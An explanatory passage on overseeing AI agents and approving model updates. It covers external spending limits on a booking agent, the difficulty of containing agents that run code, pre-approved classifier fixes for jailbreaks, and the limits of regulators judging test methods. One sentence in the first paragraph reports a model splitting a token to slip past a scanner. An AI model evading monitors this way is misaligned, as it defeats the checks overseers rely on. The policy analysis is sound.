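Runtime assurance is more convincing when an agent's actions are easy to measure. The firm with a travel-booking agent could let it spend at most $500 per booking and $5,000 per day. Software outside the agent would hold any payment over either limit until a person approved it. If the agent has no other way to pay, these limits hold whatever the model learns, but they don't ensure that travellers get the right hotel. An agent that can run its own code is harder to contain because it may look for ways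 around the monitor. OpenAI's long-horizon model, for example, split a token in two to get it past a scanner.

The case for approving a language model's changes in advance is strongest for urgent repairs. A developer that discovers a serious jailbreak should be able to install a better classifier the same day, without waiting for a regulator. A pre-approved plan could allow this if the new classifier passes fixed tests on both dangerous and ordinary requests. Choosing the tests and pass marks beforehand would also make it harder for the developer to explain away a bad result.

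But people may take advance approval to mean that a regulator has judged the new version safe, when it has judged only the method of testing. If the tests omit a necessary check, a bad update can get through, and a popular chatbot can reach hundreds of millions of people before anyone notices the fault. The developer would also have an incentive to describe major changes as routine.

Advance approval seems easier to justify for narrow repairs and narrow uses than for general retraining, new tools and new kinds of memory, which can change behaviour well beyond what the plan describes. A hospital that uses a language model only to draft discharge summaries could write a sensible plan for updating it, because doctors can check the drafts against patients' records and count the errors. If the same model also runs a public chatbot, the hospital would learn very little from that count about whether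 the chatbot is safe to update.
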